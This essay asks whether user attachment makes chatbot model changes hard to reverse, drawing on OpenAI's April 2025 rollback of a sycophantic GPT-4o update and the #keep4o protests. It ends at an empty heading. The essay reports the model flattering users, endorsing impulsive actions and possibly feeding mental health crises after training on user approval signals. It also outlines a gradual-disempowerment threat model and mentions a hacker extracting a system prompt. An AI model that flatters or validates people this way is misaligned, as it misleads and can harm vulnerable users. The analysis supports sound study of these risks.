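# Whether user attachment makes chatbot model changes hard to reverse

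## The claim that a chatbot is easier to change back than a feed

Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, change them every few weeks, and sometimes a change goes wrong. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, OpenAI withdrew it within days and restored the earlier version. Social media companies seem to find this sort of correction harder. Facebook, TikTok and X use algorithms to select and order the posts or videos in each user's feed, and people have been complaining for about a decade about what these feeds promote.

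Many people have grown attached to a particular chatbot. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, such users protested and got it back. Chatbots may still be easier to change back than feeds despite this attachment, but that depends partly on how companies control the two products.

### What fixes a chatbot's behaviour

A chatbot's replies come from a model, which users reach through an app or browser. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company sets them. It trains a base model on a broad set of ideal answers, then has the model write its own. Each answer gets a rating, and the training adjusts the network to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether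 it is safe, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts affects how the trained model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It later judged that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

After training, nobody can simply turn down one of those signals, because its effect is spread through the whole network. The company has to train again or return to a copy it saved earlier. Outside developers who build software on OpenAI's models can ask for some of these fixed, dated copies, called snapshots, by name. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that a developer can pin "gpt-4-0314", which stays the same, or use the alias "gpt-4", which points to the latest version. OpenAI's *Changelog*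 records a newer alias, "gpt-5.6", which points to gpt-5.6-sol. Not every model has a public snapshot. In *Feature Request*, another post on the forum, a user asked for a dated copy of the GPT-5 chat model so that published research would not depend on a model that might change.

Most ChatGPT users never think about snapshots. They use whichever model they get by default, and it changes often. In October 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol to subscribers on its more expensive plans and GPT-6 Luna to people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Less than seven weeks later, the more expensive plans began moving to GPT-6.2, while Free and Go kept GPT-6 Luna, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was to remain available until 23 December, according to Mondo's *ChatGPT dobio novi AI model*.

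Companies can also change a chatbot more quickly, without any training, by editing its system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation, before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company uses the prompt to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour, and revises it from time to time. OpenAI's first remedy for the flattery was a change to the system prompt. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, pointed to leaked copies from before and after, the earlier of which told the model to adapt to the user's tone. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a system prompt update that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. An O'Reilly analysis of Claude's prompts interprets many of their odder instructions as "hotfixes", stopgaps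 until the company has a sturdier repair. But VentureBeat (2025) reported that Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, called system prompts too blunt for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully, and said the company was therefore relying more on training.

Some chatbots use a router, software that sends each message to one of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes one that chooses between a fast model and a slower "reasoning" model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user asks for. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. Fortune (2025) reported that many people thought GPT-5 was a single model when it came out in August 2025.

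A company can change a chatbot considerably without touching any model, as OpenAI did with its router. Once the router was running, the share of free users who reached the reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, which raised costs. Sources told WIRED that the router had also reduced the number of daily users, since reasoning models can take minutes to reply. After four months OpenAI removed it for Free and Go users but kept it for the Plus and Pro plans, according to adn40's *OpenAI elimina el enrutador automático de modelos en ChatGPT gratuito* (2025). The removal also ended the automatic transfer of emotionally sensitive conversations to the reasoning model. OpenAI said the fast model had become good enough to handle them, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025).

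Users usually experience the combined result of all this as a persona, a stable manner and character. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions ChatGPT's "default personality" and acknowledges that no single default could suit the 500 million people then using it each week. Chatbots now also use stored details about each user, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes, so two people using the same model may get rather different treatment.

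### What fixes a feed's ranking

Computer scientists call the algorithms behind social media recommender systems, as Arvind Narayanan explains in a 2023 primer for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The core of such a system is a set of predictions. For each post that it might show, it estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, share it, reply to it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a number, the ranking weight, and adds up the results:

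score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(repost) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. Twitter, now X, released some of its code in 2023, and NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics highlighted the scoring weights that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, had found in it. A like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply answered by the original poster as 75 retweets.

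Suppose a feed weights likes at 0.5, retweets at 1 and replies at 27, and a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 2% chance of retweeting it and a 1% chance of replying. Post A's score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.34. Post B is twice as likely to get a like, equally likely to get a retweet, and has only a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.027, or about 0.15. Cutting the weight on replies from 27 to 5 changes the scores to 0.12 for A and 0.125 for B, which puts B ahead without any new posts or retraining.

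X released a newer version of its code in January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, publicly promised to do so (PPC Land, 2026). The predictions now come from a model based on Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, but xAI still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. On a personal site, nisalrenuja counts 22 predicted signals in the code, followed by adjustments for repeated authors and for accounts the user does not follow. Engineers can change the weights while the system runs, and platforms often do change them. Narayanan noted in a second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter had already revised its published file once since releasing the code.

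Both products use weighted signals, some of which come from what users do. A chatbot company applies the weighting during training, and the effects stay in the model until the company trains or restores another. A feed applies its weighting each time someone opens the app.

### The argument

The claim that chatbots are easier to correct runs as follows.

1. A chatbot's faults show in single replies, so people find them soon.
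2. One company holds dated copies of the model and can put an earlier one back.
3. Little outside the model has adapted to it, so switching back is cheap.
4. Recommender feeds do worse on all three counts.

Therefore chatbots are easier to correct than feeds.

This argument is a reconstruction. No researcher, developer or commentator seems to have stated all of it, though several have asserted parts of it, usually while making some other point. It covers only how easily a bad change can be undone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. Someone who accepts the four premises can agree with him and still think the mistake was easy to undo.

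The public reaction to the flattering GPT-4o makes the first premise appealing. VentureBeat described one user's report that ChatGPT had called a joke business idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. Anyone who reads that reply can see what is wrong with it. A single nasty post in a feed is much weaker evidence of a fault in the ranking, because a person wrote it and it might have appeared under any ranking. To find out whether Twitter's algorithm amplified divisive posts, Pandey, Milli and their colleagues ran a randomised experiment whose design they had registered in advance. Their study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found among other things that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them, a fault that appears only in the aggregate.

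In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, less than a week after deploying it. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. This undramatic case supports the second premise, that a company can roll back a chatbot model. Discussing GPT-4o, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute argued that nobody could have rolled it back if it had been an open-source model. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can keep running it. The premise therefore covers only models that stay on a company's own servers, as the ones in ChatGPT do.

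Jasmine Sun, who writes the newsletter jasmi.news, comes closest to making this claim. Sun's 2025 essay compares the flattering GPT-4o to feeds optimized for engagement, then notes that OpenAI could make the model less obsequious and eventually did. But the essay draws a different lesson, attributing the trouble to conflicts between safety and product goals, and between what people say they want and what they reward with clicks. A company would still face those conflicts even if it could steer its model perfectly.

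Nobody in this group argues for the third premise directly, but one has to assume it to conclude from OpenAI putting the old model back that doing so was easy.

The claim also assumes that feeds are hard to change back. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI because they are very good at serving short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. But a harmful feed can still be easy to reset, and X's engineers can alter a ranking weight faster than anyone can train a model. If feeds are hard to change back, the most likely reasons are that their harms are discovered slowly and that people have shaped their work to suit the ranking, as publishers did after Facebook changed its formula in 2018.

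Other commentators liken chatbots to feeds, which makes the contrast in the fourth premise less natural. VentureBeat reported that critics of the April update compared the model to social media algorithms that favour addiction and validation over accuracy. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned that GPT-4o was merely bad at flattery and that later systems would flatter users less detectably. Developers have also begun to build chatbots with a feed's objective. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that its developers optimised for social engagement through 15 rounds of development over 15 months. Engagement trended strongly upward over the nine months after launch. Violations of instructions also fell by 78%, so the same programme made the model both more obedient and more engaging.

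### Why reversibility matters, and where attachment comes in

Reversibility matters most to people who fear that humans will gradually lose control over AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. On this account, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems have always needed human work and thought to function. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spread the damage by using their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. The result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

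Kulveit and colleagues include companionship in their account of how people could lose influence to AI. They point to AI romantic partners and to the growing number of people who describe leading models as close friends, and they expect AI to find psychological weak spots more efficiently than the recommendation algorithms that have already made online content more addictive. They also hold that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss of influence. Someone who shares this worry has reason to care whether one company can undo one update, because if people come to depend on each change soon after a company makes it, fewer changes can still be corrected.

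Attachment bears on the third premise. After the April rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. A person who confides in a model every night has adapted to it, as has a person who builds their working day around its habits. Both are outside the model, just as a publisher is outside a feed. Switching models disrupts these users, and they can make the switch harder for the company by complaining or cancelling their subscriptions.

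User attachment does not weaken the first two premises, since the fault may still be obvious and the old snapshot ready to run. The conclusion might also hold, because it is comparative, and a chatbot with unhappy users could still be easier to correct than a feed that whole trades depend on. How much attachment weakens the third premise depends on whether a reversal requires only running the old model again or also returning the people around it to roughly where they were.

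## What counts as reversing a change

A change to a chatbot is technically reversible if the earlier version still exists and the company can serve it again. It is practically reversible if the company can switch back without more expense or disruption than it is willing to accept. A full reversal also returns users, and anyone else the change affected, to roughly where they were before. The premise that switching back is easy concerns practical reversibility. Attachment affects full reversal too, because people do not necessarily go back to their old habits when the old model returns.

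A change can be technically reversible without being practically reversible. In April 2025, OpenAI was withdrawing a flattering update to GPT-4o, known internally as HH, and had to choose an older version to replace it. The most recent one, GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported that OpenAI went back only to GG because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI could have undone the March update too, since developers could still request a snapshot dated 20 November 2024, the last fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI has published, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

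How much a company will give up to reverse a change depends on its priorities as well as its technology. A company that minded flattery more, or cared less about coding, might have gone back to the November version. So when a company leaves a fault in place, outsiders often can't tell whether removing it would have meant giving up a lot or the company didn't mind the fault much.

Full reversal is harder still. OpenAI acknowledged that HH's responses had fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as well as flattering people. If someone sent a furious message to a relative on Saturday because of an approving reply from ChatGPT, the relative had still read it when the old model returned on Tuesday. Many users, though, only received some silly compliments, which left nothing to put right.

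### Rollback, replacement, retirement and restoration

People use "reversed" to mean different things when a company changes a model, and most of them happened to GPT-4o. In a rollback, the company withdraws an update and restores the earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025. In a replacement, it substitutes a new model for the one people were using. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, after GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days by Wu's count.

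Retiring a model ends users' access to it. Companies often retire a model when they replace it as the default, but they can also keep the old one available. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and withdrew it at the same time. It restored the model for paying users after they protested, then retired it again in February 2026.

Restoring a retired model reverses a change only in part, because the newer model stays. GPT-5 was still the default after GPT-4o came back. In April, OpenAI withdrew a version that it considered faulty, which is evidence that a company can correct a mistake. In August, it brought back GPT-4o, which had scored almost three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5 on OpenAI's own test. That decision is evidence that users can get a company to undo part of a correction.

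Once a company has retired a model, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the change is technically reversible. In March 2025 OpenAI let developers use the then-current ChatGPT version of GPT-4o under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", and said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a model with a date in its name. It removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026 and, when Wu wrote in August, had not published a dated copy of the later GPT-4o, though it may well have kept one privately.

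### How OpenAI released and withdrew the flattering update

The April rollback is the best evidence for the claim that chatbots are easy to correct. OpenAI rolled out the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Altman said on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users began complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

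OpenAI watched how people used the new version for two days, and by Sunday it had decided to act. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. CNN (2025) reporter Anna Stewart then tested the result by asking ChatGPT whether she was a god. ChatGPT offered to explore the idea metaphorically, but said there was no evidence that any human is an actual deity.

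The episode lasted less than a week. It caused OpenAI some embarrassment, took several teams about a day of work, and meant losing whatever improvements HH contained. The last update, at least, was therefore reversible in practice as well as technically.

OpenAI traced the fault to training. The update combined the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with attempts to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI thought the clicks had probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH afterwards concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Memory also seemed to worsen the flattery in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

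Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a prepared set of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it relied on to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back every day.

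People whose job was to talk to the model and judge its tone warned that HH felt off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI chose the numbers over their impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

The company's tests missed the fault, but the public noticed it within a weekend. This suggests that people notice this kind of fault quickly, and that a company may not be reliable at noticing a less obvious one.

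### Users who wanted the update back

HH had been available for about four days when OpenAI began to withdraw it, so few people could have become attached to it, but some still objected. In *Feedback on the conversational style options in GPT-4o*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user said the 25 April version had been more natural and more helpful for creative work, and asked OpenAI to offer a choice of styles. Another user in the thread had been sending daily complaints and getting no response. In *Frustrations with GPT 4o's recent changes*, a paying user hoped for an update that would undo the rollback as a birthday present, and said they might cancel.

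These few posts come from people who felt strongly enough to write them. One writer complains about instrumental dependency, which means relying on a model because it suits one's work, rather than about losing a companion. Some of the other complaints, such as shorter answers and muddled facts, have little to do with flattery. The complaints don't seem to have made the rollback noticeably harder for OpenAI.

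In a third thread, *Feedback from a ChatGPT Plus User*, users disagreed about whether OpenAI had really restored the earlier model. A cardiologist who used ChatGPT to draft medical reports complained that it had become rigid and no longer offered insights of its own. Someone replied that OpenAI had just gone back to the old weights. Another user said the model was not even close to its state before 25 April, and the cardiologist agreed, calling the change a partial rollback at best.

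They may have had a point. OpenAI restored the earlier weights but also changed the system prompt used with them, as its system card for GPT-5 confirms. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quoted a copy of the new prompt that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted. The copy included instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A person who had liked GPT-4o since long before HH could therefore have noticed a difference after the rollback and disliked it.

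But according to the same system card, prompts have a more limited effect than training, and users' memories of particular versions are not very reliable. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyses Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025 and quotes one user who remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the comparison, because there is no public snapshot of the version it restored.

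The forum posts don't show what would have happened if HH had stayed in place for a year. OpenAI withdrew it before most users had time to build anything around it, which may be a large part of why the rollback was so easy.

### What the rollback left in place

Two days after the release, Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates for making GPT-4o's personality too sycophantic, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. OpenAI withdrew only one of those updates. The restored version, GG, again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

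More than three months later, when OpenAI released GPT-5, it published a comparison with the most recent GPT-4o. On conversations designed to draw out sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had scored the new model's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. The rollback could not have achieved this improvement, which came from building a new model.

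Going back further would probably have helped only a little. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every language model tested offered more considerations supporting the user than opposing them, and on average every model agreed with and flattered participants. The first few models released were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but the slight upward trend since 2024 was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). An older version of GPT-4o might have flattered people less than GG, but OpenAI had no version without sycophancy to restore.

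Rollbacks therefore work well against faults that a recent update introduced, but poorly against faults that all of a company's models share. The company's models were all sycophantic to some degree, but HH was much more so, and the rollback removed that increase. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fixing the rest would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

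The harm to users did not end with the rollback either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. They describe the chatbot as an echo chamber for some people throughout the spring and summer, so most of these cases cannot be attributed to the few days of HH. A crisis during a conversation also does not prove that the conversation caused it. But if ChatGPT contributed to even some of these cases, serving a different model could not undo the harm to those people.

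Most users were probably affected much less. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, researchers also made chatbots more sycophantic than any of the models they compared, and these chatbots did not polarize people's choices. A few people can still be seriously harmed when the average effect is close to zero. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. An ordinary experiment would include very few such people, and the figure does not show how many were unwell before they started using ChatGPT.

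### Faults that no single reply shows

HH seems to support the argument's first premise, that a chatbot's faults show in single replies, but users in OpenAI's A/B test saw its replies and liked them. Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, compared the update to New Coke, which did well in taste tests but which many customers hated after Coca-Cola launched it in 1985. In a post quoted by Fortune, Piper suggested that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that flattery everywhere is too much. If so, part of HH's problem was how often it flattered people, which no single reply could show.

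*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues more generally that safety work pays too little attention to harms that build up through repeated use, because it concentrates on catastrophes and individual bad outputs. The paper calls this "trajectory neglect".

Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read the replies separately could approve all of them. Over many sessions, however, the assistant may keep endorsing the same account of events and learn which explanations the person accepts, making it harder and harder for the person to consider any other.

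Such harms are difficult to find. Users can't take a screenshot of a gradual loss of confidence in their own judgement the way they can of a dangerous answer. The cause is often unclear, since someone who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot may be using it because they are isolated. Researchers also have to decide what to measure and follow people long enough to measure it, and an average across all users can hide a group that is doing badly.

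Li and colleagues take much of this from research on social media, where a person may see only a narrow range of views for months even if every post in their feed is acceptable. The premise was meant to distinguish chatbots from social media, but they may not differ for harms of this kind. Chatbots could even be worse. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, while a chatbot can write an answer to the user's latest objection, remember it in the next session, and draw on it when the conversation moves from work to a marriage. Fewer people can inspect a private conversation than a public post, because usually only the user and the company can see it.

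Li and colleagues present these points as hypotheses, and the studies they cite have mixed results. In a three-week study, repeated conversations with a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social interactions. A four-week experiment assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation and found no significant effects from either. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the experiment did not randomise amount of use, so their problems may have led them to use it more.

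OpenAI's experience is better evidence that slow harms take longer to find. In March 2025, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders began getting emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, and not yet for signs of psychological distress. The less validating GPT-5 became the default in August, about five months after those emails, whereas OpenAI had taken three days to decide that HH was a mistake.

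This delay was partly OpenAI's choice. It stored the conversations and could have searched them for distress earlier, as it now does. A company that looks for harms that develop slowly may therefore find them faster than OpenAI did in 2025. Checking whole conversations is still harder than checking individual replies. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, found the new model better at recognising mental health problems but unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI responded that it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

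The premise therefore holds for faults as blatant as HH's and is doubtful for faults that emerge over weeks. Slower faults also give people more time to get used to a model before anyone tries to change it. By August 2025, some users wanted back much of what OpenAI had been trying to remove. They were asking Altman to bring back the "yes man" because nobody in their lives had ever been supportive of them, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman revealed the heartbreaking truth behind its users’ attachment*.

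## What users become attached to

The people who asked Altman for the "yes man" back wanted companionship. Others who joined the same protest had built their work around GPT-4o, thought GPT-5 was worse, or resented that OpenAI had not consulted them. Because all of them could post "bring back 4o", counting protesters does not show how many were attached to the model. A company can satisfy some of these people easily, but others may accept only the old model, kept running indefinitely.

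### Four complaints behind one demand

Suppose a company replaces its chatbot's model overnight and four people demand the old one back. The company adds it to a menu beside the new one. All four are pleased, but one of them keeps using the new model. That person was angry at having a choice removed, and the menu restored it.

The other three users go back to the old model. The company then improves the new one until most people prefer it in blind comparisons. One of the three now switches, because their only objection was that the new model was worse. Another agrees that the new model is better but has two years of prompts and templates that suit the old one, and switches only after getting help to convert them. This user's attachment is an instrumental dependency. The last user has nothing to convert and no complaint about quality, but still refuses to switch because they see the new model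 as someone else, which makes their attachment relational.

Users often have more than one of these complaints at once. Someone who has written a novel with a chatbot may need it for the sequel and also miss its company. But the distinction matters, because only dislike of a worse product is evidence that the change was a mistake. The other three can arise even when the new model is an improvement.

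### What people posted under #keep4o

Much of the evidence about these motives comes from #keep4o, the hashtag that protesters used on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published under the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, around GPT-4o's first removal and return. Two researchers read all the posts and marked which of ten themes each one contained. About 27% expressed relational attachment and 13% instrumental dependency, with 6% counted in both. Nearly 59% fitted none of the themes.

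Many of the relational posts are about a named individual. One person said goodbye to "Hugh", their "best AI friend", and regretted not getting the chance to do so earlier. In an instrumental post, someone who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow.

The 13% is a poor measure of how many people needed GPT-4o for work. Only 55 posts, under 4%, mentioned productivity or automating tasks. Most of the others were included under a theme called "personal relevance", which covers feeling confident, validated and understood. That sounds closer to companionship than to work, and the two researchers often disagreed about which posts it applied to (kappa = 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

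The relational figure may be too low because it evidently leaves out the most common theme, treating the model as more than a tool, which the researchers found in 489 posts. A few frequent posters could also have shifted all these percentages, since 28% of the posts came from ten accounts and 79 posts came from a single account.

People who relied on GPT-4o for work may simply have had less reason to post, especially developers, who could still request it.

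Wu studied a much larger set of 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, which 6,270 accounts published under the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts using Wu's written rules. About 40% of the posts clear enough to interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each post could count towards at most two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
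|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and response quality | 30.6% |
| User rights and legitimacy | 29.3% |
| Lack of an equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalized support and shared history | 11.4% |

Among the reasons users gave, "trust and relational continuity" corresponds fairly well to relational attachment, and "user rights" to anger at having a choice removed. The other reasons are harder to classify, because people with different attachments could give the same one. For example, a novelist whose drafts had got worse and a person who had lost a confidant could both write that nothing else was equivalent to GPT-4o. Of the posts that praised its style or the quality of its responses, 42% also mentioned trust or the relationship, and only 11% gave no other reason.

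Of the posts that appealed to user rights, 34% gave no other reason, a higher share than for any of the other main reasons. Some people evidently objected to the decision without saying they would miss anything in particular.

Wu checked the coding of reasons on only 200 posts, by comparing the judgements of five language models and one person. The person agreed well with the majority of the models about which posts mentioned the lack of an equivalent (kappa 0.80), but less well about trust (0.62) and shared history (0.52). The top four reasons are close enough that better coding could change their ranking. Wu also points out that people gave these reasons in public and may have had other motives.

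### Anger at losing a choice

Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to resist when someone takes a choice away. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* follows Jack Brehm in describing it as a motivation to restore a threatened freedom. People may argue back, disparage whoever imposed the restriction or become aggressive. How strongly they react depends partly on how severe the restriction seems and what it means for their future. *Exploring college students’ resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* applies the theory to technology that people are required to use. It describes how a person first perceives a threat to their freedom, then responds with anger and critical thoughts about its source.

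According to research cited in *Unveiling the effects of consumers' psychological distance on their reactance*, people value a freedom more once they think it is under threat. This effect of reactance is easy to confuse with attachment. Someone who was mildly content with GPT-4o on the Wednesday before its removal could have longed for it by Friday partly because it was gone. If so, the old model should become less desirable to that person once the choice is restored, which would not happen for someone who had lost a companion.

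Lai looked for reactance by searching the #keep4o posts for words and phrases about lost choice and for protest about rights, consent and users' say in decisions. Lai also graded the mentions of lost choice by how coercive they made the change sound. Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. It appeared in 16 of the 31 posts (51.6%) with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "dictated". The language of grief and betrayal appeared in 19.3% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 13.4% of the others, a gap small enough to be chance.

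Reactance would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show that losing the choice caused the protest. Someone who already cared about user rights may have been quicker to describe the update as coercion. The word lists may also have created part of the link. Lai meant them to be separate, but the published examples include "removed without consent" as coercive language and "consent" as rights language, so a single phrase could count as both. With only 31 posts in the most coercive group, a few such phrases would matter. An experiment would provide much stronger evidence. A company could move some users to a new model without asking, let others choose the same model, and compare their reactions.

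The word lists also caught only about a tenth of the posts in which the human readers saw a loss of choice. Lai's published error rates imply that the readers saw it in some form in about 45% of all the posts, and in explicit or coercive terms in about 23%. The 45% figure includes remarks that the change had been sudden. Even so, protesters in August 2025 seem to have mentioned losing a choice about as often as losing a companion.

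In 46% of the posts where Wu found an explicit demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, while in 42% they wanted continued access to GPT-4o. Resistance of this sort depends on how a company makes a change as well as on what it changes. A company that faced fierce protest over one replacement might face much less over the next if it gave people notice and a choice.

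### Japanese and English reactions

Complaints also differed between Japanese and English posts. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, over 90% of them from X, and put each post in a single category. Attachment accounted for 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. A post counted as attachment if its writer described the model as something like a trusted partner or responded emotionally to losing its personality. The English posts contained more insults, more criticism of how OpenAI had acted, and many more memes and jokes that fitted no category. Only six of the 150 posts mainly compared the two models' performance.

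Naito attributes the gap to culture, on the theory that people in Japan tend to define themselves through their relationships, while people in Western countries tend to define themselves more independently. The study did not measure this. Japanese and English speakers on X may also differ in age or in what they used ChatGPT for.

The coding rules probably widened the gap somewhat. Naito and a language model coded the posts separately, and Naito put ambiguous ones in the more emotional category. Posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. But the two coders disagreed about only 27 posts, many of them sarcastic or joking posts in English, so the rules are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

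Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which a company or regulator can change a model without serious resistance. The comparison suggests that this period might end sooner in some places than others, although posts from two days cannot show how attachment grows over time. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o everywhere at once, and a company that watched only the English reaction could have misjudged how many complaining users were grieving.

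### What the protest cannot show about other users

Wu's 6,270 accounts amount to about seven for every million ChatGPT users, based on the 900 million weekly users that *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports by February 2026. The number of attached users could be far larger, since most people never post about software, and someone who loves a chatbot may prefer not to say so in public. But nobody can estimate that number from #keep4o posts, because people who liked GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to use the hashtag.

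The 36.7% figure for trust and relational continuity is a share of the posts that used a protest hashtag and gave a reason, not a share of GPT-4o's users. Each account in the collection wrote almost ten posts on average. Measuring how common relational attachment was would have required a survey of randomly chosen users, ideally both before and after the change.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides better evidence about whether ordinary people found the newer models worse. In the study, 1,500 people discussed decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to give away, with either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, without being told which. On five-point scales, those who used GPT-5.2 rated their chatbot 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable than those who used GPT-4o did. They were also 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot for a later task. The differences are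 modest, and GPT-5.2 came out some months after GPT-5, the model people were protesting about. Participants also had little opportunity to become attached to a chatbot in short conversations about such decisions.

An average preference can hide large differences between people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, a 2026 paper, seven people compared outputs from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The group tended to favour GPT-5 when it was set to reason at length, but one person still preferred GPT-4o overall and for its authenticity and emotional effect. With GPT-5 on its automatic setting, one person preferred GPT-4o on four of six criteria, while another preferred GPT-5 on all six. A protester who said that GPT-5 was worse could have been right about their own conversations even if most people would have disagreed.

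### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

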